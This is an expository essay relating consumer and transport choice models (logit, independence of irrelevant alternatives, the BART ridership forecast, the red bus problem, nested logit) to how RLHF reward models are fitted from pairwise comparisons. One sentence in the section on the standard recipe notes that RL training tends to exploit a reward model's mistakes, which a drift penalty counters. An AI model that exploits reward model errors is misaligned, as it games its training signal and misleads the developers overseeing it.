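# What consumer choice research teaches about learning reward functions from comparisons

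## How a comparison becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater usually sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The formula that connects picks to scores comes from psychology and statistics. Economists and market researchers began using it in the 1970s to predict which train, car or brand of paper towel people would choose. Researchers in their field, discrete choice analysis, have since found cases where the formula fails and extended it to handle them.

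*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, the president at the time, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record consists of the question, the preferred answer and the other answer.

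In the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, the developer first trains a language model on written examples of good answers. The reward model is often a pretrained language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to its starting point, because training otherwise tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now used alongside training on example answers and training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, but this method uses the same choice formula.

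### From noisy choices to a formula

The same person may choose differently between the same two answers on different days. A random utility model allows for this by splitting each option's utility into two parts.

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

V(A) is the systematic part, which depends on things the researcher can describe. The random part ε(A) covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or a feature nobody recorded. The person picks the option with the highest U. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) apply this directly to language models, treating the request as the situation, the possible answers as the options, and V as the reward.

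To calculate probabilities from the model, we must specify how the random part is distributed. The usual assumption is that each option's noise independently follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value no greater than t is exp(−exp(−t)). Its density resembles the normal bell curve but has a longer tail on the right. Researchers use it largely because it simplifies the calculation. The economist Daniel McFadden noted in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that normally distributed noise allowed more flexible models but made the computation impractical beyond four options. With Gumbel noise, the probabilities can be derived in a few lines. The derivation below, for three options A, B and C, follows the plan of Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*.

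Begin with A's rivals. A wins if it beats the better of B and C, so only the larger of U(B) and U(C) matters. The probability that both are at most t is the product of two Gumbel probabilities:

exp(−exp(V(B) − t)) × exp(−exp(V(C) − t)) = exp(−exp(M − t)), where M = ln(exp V(B) + exp V(C))

The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution, now centred on M. The two rivals have collapsed into one, with systematic utility M.

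Next, compare A with this single rival. If A's noise happens to equal t, A wins whenever the rival's noise is below t + V(A) − M, which has probability exp(−exp(M − V(A) − t)). Averaging over all values of t, with the Gumbel density exp(−t) × exp(−exp(−t)) as the weight, and substituting u = exp(−t), leaves the integral of exp(−u × (1 + exp(M − V(A)))) for u from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1 / (1 + exp(M − V(A))). Putting M back in gives

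P(A) = exp V(A) / (exp V(A) + exp V(B) + exp V(C))

The argument works for any number of rivals. This is the multinomial logit: each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its systematic utility. With only A and B on offer it shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

which is the Bradley-Terry model, the rule that most reward models use. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, often written σ(z).

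Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1. The formula gives σ(1), or 73%, as the probability that a rater prefers A. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Since raters compare answers to the same request, adding a different constant to the scores for each request would not change any prediction. The comparisons therefore cannot establish whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

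Now add an answer C with a score of 0. The probabilities become 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. Both A and B have lost some share, but the ratio between them is still about 2.7 to 1, because

P(A) / P(B) = exp(V(A) − V(B))

and nothing about C appears on the right. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set, meaning the options a person sees when making one choice. It is a strong restriction, and it breaks down when some of the options closely resemble one another.

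### Fitting the scores, and what they leave open

Fitting runs the formula backwards. The developer looks for the reward function r that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood:

sum over all comparisons of ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a rater who picks A adds ln 0.73, or −0.31, to the log-likelihood, and a rater who picks B adds ln 0.27, or −1.31. The less likely choice also has a larger effect on the scores, because the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap between them is 0.27 when the rater picks A and −0.73 when the rater picks B. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the slopes sum to zero at a gap of about 1.

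A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features. Liu and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes internally, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features then estimates the weights. A transport economist runs the same regression with fares and travel times as the features. The economist can interpret the weights because she chose the features, whereas the reward model's features have no labels. Developers also usually retrain the network that produces those features while they estimate the weights.

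The size of the scores needs as much care as their zero point. Suppose two groups of raters have identical tastes. One reads carefully and prefers A to B 73% of the time. The other reads in a hurry, which doubles its noise, and prefers A only 62% of the time. Fitting a model to each group separately gives a score gap of 1 for the careful group and 0.5 for the hurried one. Those choices alone cannot show whether the second group cares less about the difference or pays less attention to it. The size of utility differences relative to the noise is called scale, and Bierlaire shows that the data identify only the product of scale and taste. As scale falls towards zero, every option becomes equally likely, and as it grows without limit, the best option is always chosen. The ratios between taste weights can still be identified, because scale cancels out of them.

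In RLHF, the scale of the scores also affects what the trained model does. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r / β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With β at 1, a score gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds between them by 2.7, and a gap of 2 by 7.4. Noisier raters produce smaller gaps and so a smaller change in the language model, unless the developer rescales the scores or adjusts the penalty.

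The source of the noise is also ambiguous. McFadden pointed out that a single person whose utilities vary from one occasion to the next is formally equivalent to a population of people who have fixed but different utilities and each choose once. A 73% preference for A may therefore mean that every rater leans towards A but sometimes wavers, or that 73% of raters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. The two cases produce the same data when each rater judges a pair once.

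### Products as bundles of features

Market researchers usually want to know what each feature contributes to a product's utility, rather than the utility of the whole product, and they want to know this even for products that nobody sells yet. Conjoint analysis is a survey method for estimating these contributions. People choose among, rank or rate designed product profiles, and the researcher works out the value of the features from their responses. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, give the example of a menu of paper towels that differ in price, number of sheets, absorbency, strength when wet and brand.

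Suppose the towels differ in only two of those features, price and wet strength, with two levels each. For one shopper, a price of $2 rather than $3 adds 1.0 to utility, and high rather than ordinary wet strength adds 0.5. These numbers are part-worths, the utility that one level of one feature adds for one person. A towel's utility is the sum of its part-worths, and the multinomial logit turns these utilities into the probability of choosing each towel from a menu of all four.

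| Towel | Utility | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, $2 | 1.5 | 46% |
| Ordinary, $2 | 1.0 | 28% |
| Strong, $3 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Ordinary, $3 | 0 | 10% |

A dollar is worth 1.0 units of utility to this shopper and strength is worth 0.5, so strength is worth about 50 cents if utility falls linearly with price. That figure is a ratio of two utilities, so it does not depend on the scale used to measure utility.

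A conjoint researcher designs the profiles so that strength and price vary separately, but the two answers about the South African president differed in several ways at once. The preferred answer was correct, much longer, and more cautious than the other, so one choice isn't enough to tell which of these qualities the rater valued. A reward model has to separate their effects using whatever variation happens to occur across many pairs. If correct answers also tend to be long, the model can attribute some of the raters' preference for correctness to length.

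### From hats and shoes to language models

In 1927 the psychologist Leon Thurstone introduced the first random utility model, with normal noise, to explain how people judge which of two stimuli is stronger. Four years later, at the second meeting of the Econometric Society, he proposed measuring preferences by asking people questions such as how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. He collected answers about hats, shoes and overcoats, fitted a utility function to each pair of goods, and checked whether the three fits agreed.

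According to Ben-Akiva and colleagues' history, the economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected from the audience that Thurstone's curves could not be used to forecast how demand would respond to a price change. They also argued that the exact point at which a person is indifferent between two bundles of whole hats and shoes is poorly defined, and doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour inside one. In 1942 Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman went further, writing that the method's shortcomings "probably cannot be overcome in any experiment involving economic stimuli and human beings."

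Ben-Akiva and colleagues show that Thurstone could have answered the complaint about prices simply by including in each bundle the money left over for other purchases. The doubt about prediction was more serious, because Thurstone had not examined whether stating a point of indifference was similar enough to spending a real budget for one to forecast the other. For about forty years, economists made little use of stated choices, which people make in a survey or experiment, and relied on revealed choices, which people make in real life.

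In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for paired comparisons. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. He took independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as an axiom and proved that the probability of choosing an option must then be proportional to a positive number attached to it. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago lecture handout, derives the formula both from Gumbel noise and from Luce's axiom. A developer who uses the logit formula for choices among several answers accepts IIA, intentionally or not, under either derivation.

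McFadden joined the two routes in work published in 1974 by showing that independent, identically distributed noise yields Luce's formula if and only if it is Gumbel noise. (McFadden called it Weibull noise in papers of the period.) McFadden later recalled in Access Magazine drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to find a practical way to use these ideas in empirical models. Economists could now estimate tastes from records of people's choices and forecast demand for options that did not yet exist.

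Surveys came back into use through marketing. Early conjoint studies in the 1970s asked people to rank features by importance and rate their levels. The results helped in targeting advertisements but did not predict demand reliably. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth, and separately David Hensher and Louviere, instead asked people to choose from menus, as they would in a shop. A few years later, McFadden and others showed how to analyse the results as random utility choices. Choice-based conjoint is now a standard tool for forecasting demand for consumer products.

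*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the same formula into deep reinforcement learning. The researchers trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving the agents the true objective. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which showed better behaviour, typically within three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A neural network learned a reward for each moment, and the researchers applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the two clips' total rewards. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

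Christiano and colleagues credited Bradley, Terry and Luce for the formula but modified it. Under Gumbel noise, mistakes become very rare when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, people would choose the better clip 99.3% of the time. Christiano and colleagues thought real people keep making mistakes at some constant rate, so they assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the gap. They also rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, which sets the zero point and the scale by convention.

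### Three assumptions

The usual reward model is pooled, meaning that it fits one function to all raters' choices as if they shared the same tastes. Koyejo observes in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that most machine learning applications pool people this way and that the differences between them may matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats pooling as a social choice decision, about whose preferences should prevail, rather than a neutral measurement of what humans prefer.

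The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the other options shown have no influence, so an answer gets the same score whatever the rater compared it with. Even data on pairs can test this. If A beats B with odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, the model requires A to beat C with odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to such cycles and attributes them to different features dominating different comparisons.

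The remaining assumption is Thurstone's, that choices in a survey reflect what people want. A rater who compares answers for a training dataset is often paid to do so and may have no use for either answer. What people say they would choose or pay can also differ systematically from what they do, which consumer researchers call hypothetical bias, but those researchers can compare their forecasts with later sales. The nearest equivalent for a reward model would be evidence of what people did with an answer, but the comparison record contains only a request, two answers and one choice.

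## Forecasting riders for a railway that did not yet exist

In 1971, San Francisco's electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), had not yet opened. McFadden saw it as an unusually hard test of the multinomial logit. If commuters weigh attributes such as time and cost, records of how they travelled before the railway opened should be enough to forecast how many would use it. His team surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

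The official forecast predicted that BART would carry about 15% of all work trips. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, says it was based loosely on a gravity model, "with a dollop of BART boosterism." Planners using a gravity model divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them. They could use the model to project flows through an existing network, but it was little help in predicting the effects of a rerouted bus line or a new kind of train.

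### Utility from minutes and cents

Kenneth Train, an economist who worked on the project, published the fitted model in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). It uses the actual journeys to work of 771 people, each of whom had driven alone, shared a car, or taken a bus, reaching the bus either on foot or by car. The model has 22 coefficients. Over the round trip, each minute of walking lowers an option's utility by 0.069, and each minute aboard a bus lowers it by 0.026. Ten extra minutes of walking therefore lower utility by 0.69, which halves the odds of choosing that option.

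The model divides the cost of a trip by the traveller's after-tax wage. The ratio of the walking-time coefficient to the cost coefficient implies that a minute of walking is as unwelcome as losing 2.43 minutes' pay. For someone who takes home $6 an hour, ten minutes of walking is as unwelcome as a $2.43 fare. The model also includes household characteristics, such as the number of cars per driver, and a constant for each way of travelling. The constants account for whatever the listed attributes miss, such as discomfort or fear of crime.

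To score BART, the researchers calculated its travel times and fares and applied the weights they already had. They had no constant for BART because nobody in the sample had ridden it, so Train used the bus constants, matching them by whether riders reached the service on foot or by car.

The new option then adds a term to the denominator of the logit formula. Take a commuter who drives alone with probability 60%, shares a car with probability 20% and takes the bus with probability 20%. If the exponential of the train's utility is half that of the bus's, the four probabilities become 55%, 18%, 18% and 9%. Each old option loses the same fraction of its share, as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires. Train points out that the forecast would have been impossible without this property, although the property is implausible when a train competes mainly with buses (the red bus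 problem). Averaging the probabilities over all commuters gives the forecast shares, which McFadden compares with the shares observed in 1975.

| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |

### Right for the wrong reasons

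McFadden concedes that the forecast was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons." The team thought people were more willing to walk to public transport than they were, so it underrated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also overestimated how many people would keep using the bus.

Train's paper shows how much the first of these errors mattered. The figures in McFadden's table exactly match a calculation in which Train removed walking to BART from everyone's options and dropped the four people who had chosen it. When Train left that option in, the model did much worse.

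| Way of reaching BART | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Removing the walkers was a fair way to test the rest of the model, because IIA allows a forecast of how people divide among the remaining options. The resulting match is much weaker evidence that the team could forecast BART's ridership. Nobody could have known before opening which option to remove, and the full forecast of 12.3% was closer to the official 15% than to the actual 6.2%. The near-perfect match is also partly luck. Four people made up 0.63% of the 1975 sample, so it had about 635 workers, and the 6.2% share represents about 39 of them. Chance alone could move a share based on so few people by nearly two percentage points either way.

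Train looked for the cause of the error. Dropping IIA did not remove it. The logit had overpredicted passengers for bus and rail together by 37%, as a failure of IIA would lead it to do, but two alternative models without the property still overpredicted them by 35% and 22%. The borrowed constant also appeared to be wrong. When Train fitted the model again to the 1975 choices, the constant for BART reached on foot was significantly below that for a bus reached on foot, so something about walking to BART put people off that the earlier options had not shared. Train also found an error in the data. The walking times for 1975 came from a simulation of the bus network planned for 1980, and nobody had lengthened them after deleting the bus lines that did not yet exist. Train called these conclusions tentative.

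McFadden later saw detailed questions about hypothetical trips as a partial remedy, because the answers can show how people perceive an unfamiliar option before it exists.

### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

Almost every answer a reward model has to score is new, as the railway was. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. Each model had appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its Bradley-Terry score directly. In reward modelling, raters typically compare each answer only once, and the answers that matter most are ones the language model has yet to write, so the scores have to be computed from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness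 conditions, a neural network fitted to enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an added constant. The proof assumes that the text features capture everything the reward depends on.

That assumption failed for BART, and Train could find out where because his model's features were labelled. He could check whether people disliked walking to a station more than walking to a bus stop, and trace the remaining errors in the other shares to walking times that were too short. A developer whose reward model overrates some new kind of answer has thousands of unlabelled features to search. But text features can capture qualities of an answer that nobody thought to list, while Train's model could use only what the survey and the transport data recorded.

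*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how badly a reward model can extrapolate. The researchers used an existing reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the correct ranking of every pair. A new reward model trained only on answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was meant to train. A second, trained only on that language model's answers, ranked 66% of those pairs correctly. Collecting comparisons on the kind of answers to be scored improved accuracy, much as a survey taken after BART opened would have improved predictions of its ridership.

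### The missing zero point

The BART model predicted how commuters would divide among ways of getting to work. It could not predict whether a good railway would lead more people to take jobs across the bay, because every option in the model involved travelling. Reward models have the same gap because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a request does not change the predicted comparisons between them. A score of 3 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem therefore does not mean that the medical answer is better, or that either is good.

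Conjoint researchers can fill this gap by adding "none of these" to the menu. The shopper in the earlier example chooses among four paper towels with utilities of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. If buying nothing has a utility of 1.0, the shopper buys nothing 22% of the time. If it has a utility of 3.0, the shopper buys nothing 67% of the time. The towels' shares relative to one another are the same in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish the two cases without the extra option. With it, they can set the utility of buying nothing to zero and measure each towel relative to that. The best towel then has a utility of 0.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

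A price can serve the same purpose when people are choosing whether to buy at all. Someone who is equally likely to buy a towel at $2.50 or keep the money values having the towel at $2.50 more than having no towel. A value of zero dollars would mean the towel is worth no more to them than having no towel, while a score of zero has no such meaning.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, carry the "none" option over to reward models by letting raters reject every answer. The score of an answer becomes

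R(answer) = ln P(answer) − ln P(reject all)

If raters choose answer A 50% of the time, answer B 20% and neither 30%, then A scores 0.51 and B scores −0.41. A positive score means that the answer meets the raters' standard for that request, which may be stricter for a factual question than for a story. However, the zero point depends on how the data are sampled. A developer who discards half the rejections to balance the data raises every score by ln 2, or 0.69, which gives some bad answers positive scores. Some developers discard all the rejections. According to Rho and Lee, the makers of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset let raters mark both answers as invalid, then excluded those cases from training.

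The zero point matters in best-of-N, a method in which a system writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. If all the answers are bad, it returns the least bad. Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that continued film reviews, simulating raters with a sentiment classifier and added Gumbel noise. Over 1,000 requests, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable answers with one candidate per request and 210 with 32, even though average quality improved. With more candidates, a bad answer is more likely to get a high score by chance. The "none" option had supplied a zero, but a fixed cut-off at zero was too lenient for the best of many noisy scores. When they raised the cut-off with the number of candidates and checked the candidates in two batches of 16, false acceptances fell to 63 and average quality fell slightly. The simulated raters followed the logit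 formula exactly, which real raters may not.

### When the right order is enough

A developer may not need a zero point, or even accurate gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model is meant to find good answers, and that it only has to rank answers correctly to do so. Cubing every score, for example, would not change which answer scores highest. It would make the predicted choice probabilities wrong, but nobody uses those after training. If they are right, much of the criticism of the Bradley-Terry model matters little, because the model can misdescribe how raters make mistakes and still rank answers correctly.

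The same argument implies that the Bradley-Terry model isn't necessary. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison. They tested both kinds of reward model with simulated raters, using each to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers did better when the labels were noisy, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

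The defence holds for best-of-N, where Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal, whatever the gaps between its scores. The system doesn't need a zero point to choose among answers, though it does need one to decide when to decline to answer.

In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the gaps between scores also matter, because they determine how far the model moves. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best policy gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it gives them 37%, 33% and 30%. Both sets of scores rank the answers in the same order, but the second policy barely differs from the starting model. A developer can correct a uniform shrinkage like this one by lowering the penalty's weight,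 but no single weight can correct scores that shrink some gaps and stretch others.

Razin and colleagues tested a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but left only small gaps between their scores. To make it, they put all the reward models on a common scale, then compressed the scores they treated as the truth without changing their order. Judged by the original scores, a language model trained on the compressed ones improved more slowly than with less accurate reward models, none of which correctly ranked more than 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. When likely answers have nearly equal scores, training changes the language model only slowly. The advantage of the less accurate reward models was partly speed, since with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

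Knowing only the order of preferences is also not enough when one policy has to serve many people or many kinds of request. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, compare this to an election in which each request votes on how the model should answer. The arithmetic is the same if the voters are people. The utilities below are illustrative values that fit their example.

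| Answer style | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Style C is nobody's favourite, but it gives the most total utility. Style A wins more comparisons, so a reward model that pools these users' choices ranks it first. More data would not help, since every comparison is already correct. Zhao and colleagues prove that any training method that uses only such comparisons can go badly wrong, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. This worst-case result does not show how often real preferences come close to the worst case.

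McFadden's forecast needed the strength of preferences too, because knowing that most commuters prefer the car to the train is not enough to predict that 6% will take the train. He inferred that strength from how often people chose each option, as a Bradley-Terry model does. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that how often people choose an option is a poor guide to how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer correct spelling to an obvious mistake and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements get the same score gap, although the safer advice matters far more.

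They therefore asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The raters said they would pay a lot to replace a spreadsheet error message with a list of data structures, and very little to replace one adequate account of the nuclear family with another. These prices measure answers to every request in the same unit, but they set no zero point, because each price values only the difference between two answers. A model trained on the prices predicted prices for held-out answers with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. That test favours the model trained on prices, because both models were judged on how well they predicted prices. The prices were also hypothetical, since the raters never had to pay.

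## Near-duplicate answers and the red bus problem

A commuter drives to work two-thirds of the time and takes a blue bus one-third of the time. A rival company then starts running red buses on the same route, with the same vehicles, timetable and stops. We would expect the commuter to drive as often as before and split the bus trips between the two colours, or 67% for the car and 17% for each bus. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter on travel choices, shows that the logit formula cannot produce this forecast. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps the odds of the car against the blue bus at 2 to 1, and two equally good buses must have equal shares. The only shares that fit are 50% for the car and 25% for each bus, which means the car would lose a quarter of its trips to the red bus.

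The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book for the *American Economic Review*. *Debreu's choice model* traces what economists now call the red bus example to that review. In the version described by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), the options are two buses and a train, and people choose each option half the time in every pair. Luce's rule then gives each option a one-third probability when all three are available, although the train's probability should stay at about half.

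The error arises because the logit formula draws separate noise for each bus. Merging two rivals into one, as in the formula's derivation, turns two buses with utility V into a single rival with utility V + ln 2. The extra ln 2 appears because the commuter can take whichever bus has the better draw. Separate draws make sense for a bus and a train, since someone who dislikes one on a given morning may not mind the other. But rain at the bus stop makes both buses equally unattractive, so adding the red bus doesn't give the commuter a second chance at a good draw.

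A city rarely has two identical bus services, but almost any answer a language model writes could be reworded. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer "dog" and "cat", the logit formula gives each guess 50%. Adding "feline" to the list cuts "dog" to 33%, even though people like dogs as much as before.

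### Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?

Xu and colleagues tested whether this flaw could make a reward model prefer the wrong answers. For training and validation, they collected 100 answers from GPT-3.5 and 100 from GPT-4 to a single question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" Both models correctly said no. GPT-3.5 usually stopped there, while GPT-4 tended to add who Oppenheimer was.

GPT-4 also simulated the raters. For each query, the researchers told it either that it wanted a concise answer (30% probability) or that it wanted to learn more about the question (70%), and it picked its favourite from the answers shown. The simulated raters chose an answer by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, however many answers the query contained.

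The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query in the first set had one answer by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4, while every query in the second had one by GPT-3.5 and three by GPT-4. They trained a reward model on each set, starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and maximising the logit likelihood of the choices. They tested both reward models on 1,000 new pairs, each with one answer by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4.

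The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated rater about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible result because whether the rater wanted a short or a long answer was random. This model scored GPT-4's answer higher in almost every pair. The reward model trained on sets of four agreed with the rater less than 50% of the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

This old experiment used only one request and no human raters, so we cannot use it to estimate how often the problem arises in practice. It is useful for showing the mechanism, which depends on the choice formula and would work the same way with newer models.

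### How the less popular answer wins

Xu and colleagues explain the failure with a smaller case. Suppose 60% of raters like one kind of answer and 40% like another. Every query shows the same three answers, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. Raters in the majority like their two answers equally and split evenly between them, so each of those answers receives 30% of the choices, while the minority's answer receives 40%.

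To reproduce these shares, the fitted scores must satisfy

r(minority) − r(majority) = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

so the reward model ranks the minority's answer first. Without the duplicate, the choices would split 60% to 40%, and the same calculation would give

r(minority) − r(majority) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41

which has the right sign. More data would not correct the first result, since the formula fits those three shares perfectly.

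The Oppenheimer example works the same way. The concise answer receives 30% of the choices and the three informative ones share 70%, or about 23% each, so the concise answer scores 0.25 higher than each of them. A reward model with these scores predicts that 44% of raters would prefer an informative answer to the concise one, when the true figure is 70%.

In effect, the fit compares how often raters choose a kind of answer with how often that kind appears. A kind that makes up three of the four answers shown must win more than 75% of the choices to get the higher reward. If a language model writes the answers and already favors the kind most raters prefer, that kind needs a larger majority, and the fitted reward can push the model away from it.

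Xu and colleagues derive the threshold for answers drawn at random from the language model. The figures below come from their formula, for a model that writes the majority's preferred kind of answer 80% of the time.

| Answers per query | Share of raters that the popular kind needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

With pairs, the threshold is 50%, because only a pair with one answer of each kind affects the comparison between kinds. In Xu and colleagues' simulations with a 60% majority, the language model wrote the kind of answer the majority preferred when trained on pairs, but almost always wrote the minority's kind when trained on larger choice sets. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, failed in the same way.

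The damage looks more extreme in the simulations than the score gap alone would make it. In the researchers' training objective, the weight of the reward grows with the size of the dataset while the penalty for drifting stays fixed, so with enough data any gap makes the language model give only one kind of answer. In the usual objective with a penalty weight of 1, a gap of ln(4/3) would only multiply the odds of the minority's answer by 4/3.

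### Grouping similar options

Transport economists handle the red bus problem with a nested logit, which puts similar options into groups called nests. Bierlaire derives the model in *Nested logit* by dropping the assumption that each option's noise is independent. Options in the same nest share part of their noise, so a commuter who dislikes one bus today probably dislikes the other.

A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how different the options within a nest are. The model first works out the value of the whole nest,

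M = λ × ln(exp(V(blue) / λ) + exp(V(red) / λ))

and then applies the ordinary logit formula to the choice between the car, with utility V(car), and the nest, with utility M. To divide the nest's share between the two buses, it applies the logit formula again to their utilities divided by λ.

For two identical buses, M is V + λ ln 2. At λ = 1, the bonus for having a second bus is ln 2, and the model is the multinomial logit again. As λ approaches zero, the bonus disappears, and the red bus takes trips only from the blue one. If the majority's two answers in the 60/40 example share a nest, the same formula implies that they lead the third answer by ln(0.6 / 0.4) − λ ln 2.

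| λ | Car's predicted share after the red bus arrives | Lead of the majority's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 59% | +0.06 |
| 0.1 | 65% | +0.34 |
| Close to 0 | 67% | +0.41 |

The repair works if the developer knows λ, but the developer cannot estimate it from the 60/40 data, because every row of the last column reproduces the shares of 30%, 30% and 40% exactly. Estimating λ would require some queries with one answer of the majority's kind and others with two, to show the effect of the duplicate. The Oppenheimer training sets had the same limitation, since every query within a set had the same mix.

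A developer also has to decide which answers belong together. An economist can put all the buses in one nest, because a city has only a few ways to travel. Answers to a medical question could be grouped by advice or by tone, and the right grouping depends on what raters care about. Mixed logit handles near-duplicates without nests, because people whose tastes favour one bus will also favour another with the same features. Both models still imply that adding an option never raises another option's share, a weaker property that decoy effects violate.

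### Near-duplicates among pairs

Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is not pronounced in standard RLHF, because it compares answers in pairs, which leave no room for an extra copy of one answer. However, they show that some other methods can fail even with pairs.

One of these is inclusive learning, which treats the probability that a language model gives an answer as the measure of how much people like it. If 60% of raters prefer a majority answer to a minority one, the method makes each majority answer 1.5 times as probable as each minority answer. Suppose there are 10 ways to write the majority's answer and 100 ways to write the minority's. The majority's answers then have a combined weight of 15 and the minority's have 100, so the language model gives a majority answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand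 words to express can be worded in far more ways than one that takes ten.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-duplicate answers can also distort scores under the standard method, a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty on large scores. The paper defines a training method as robust to clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one barely changes any score. The standard method fails this test when raters have different tastes, even if the data accurately reflect how often raters prefer each answer to every other.

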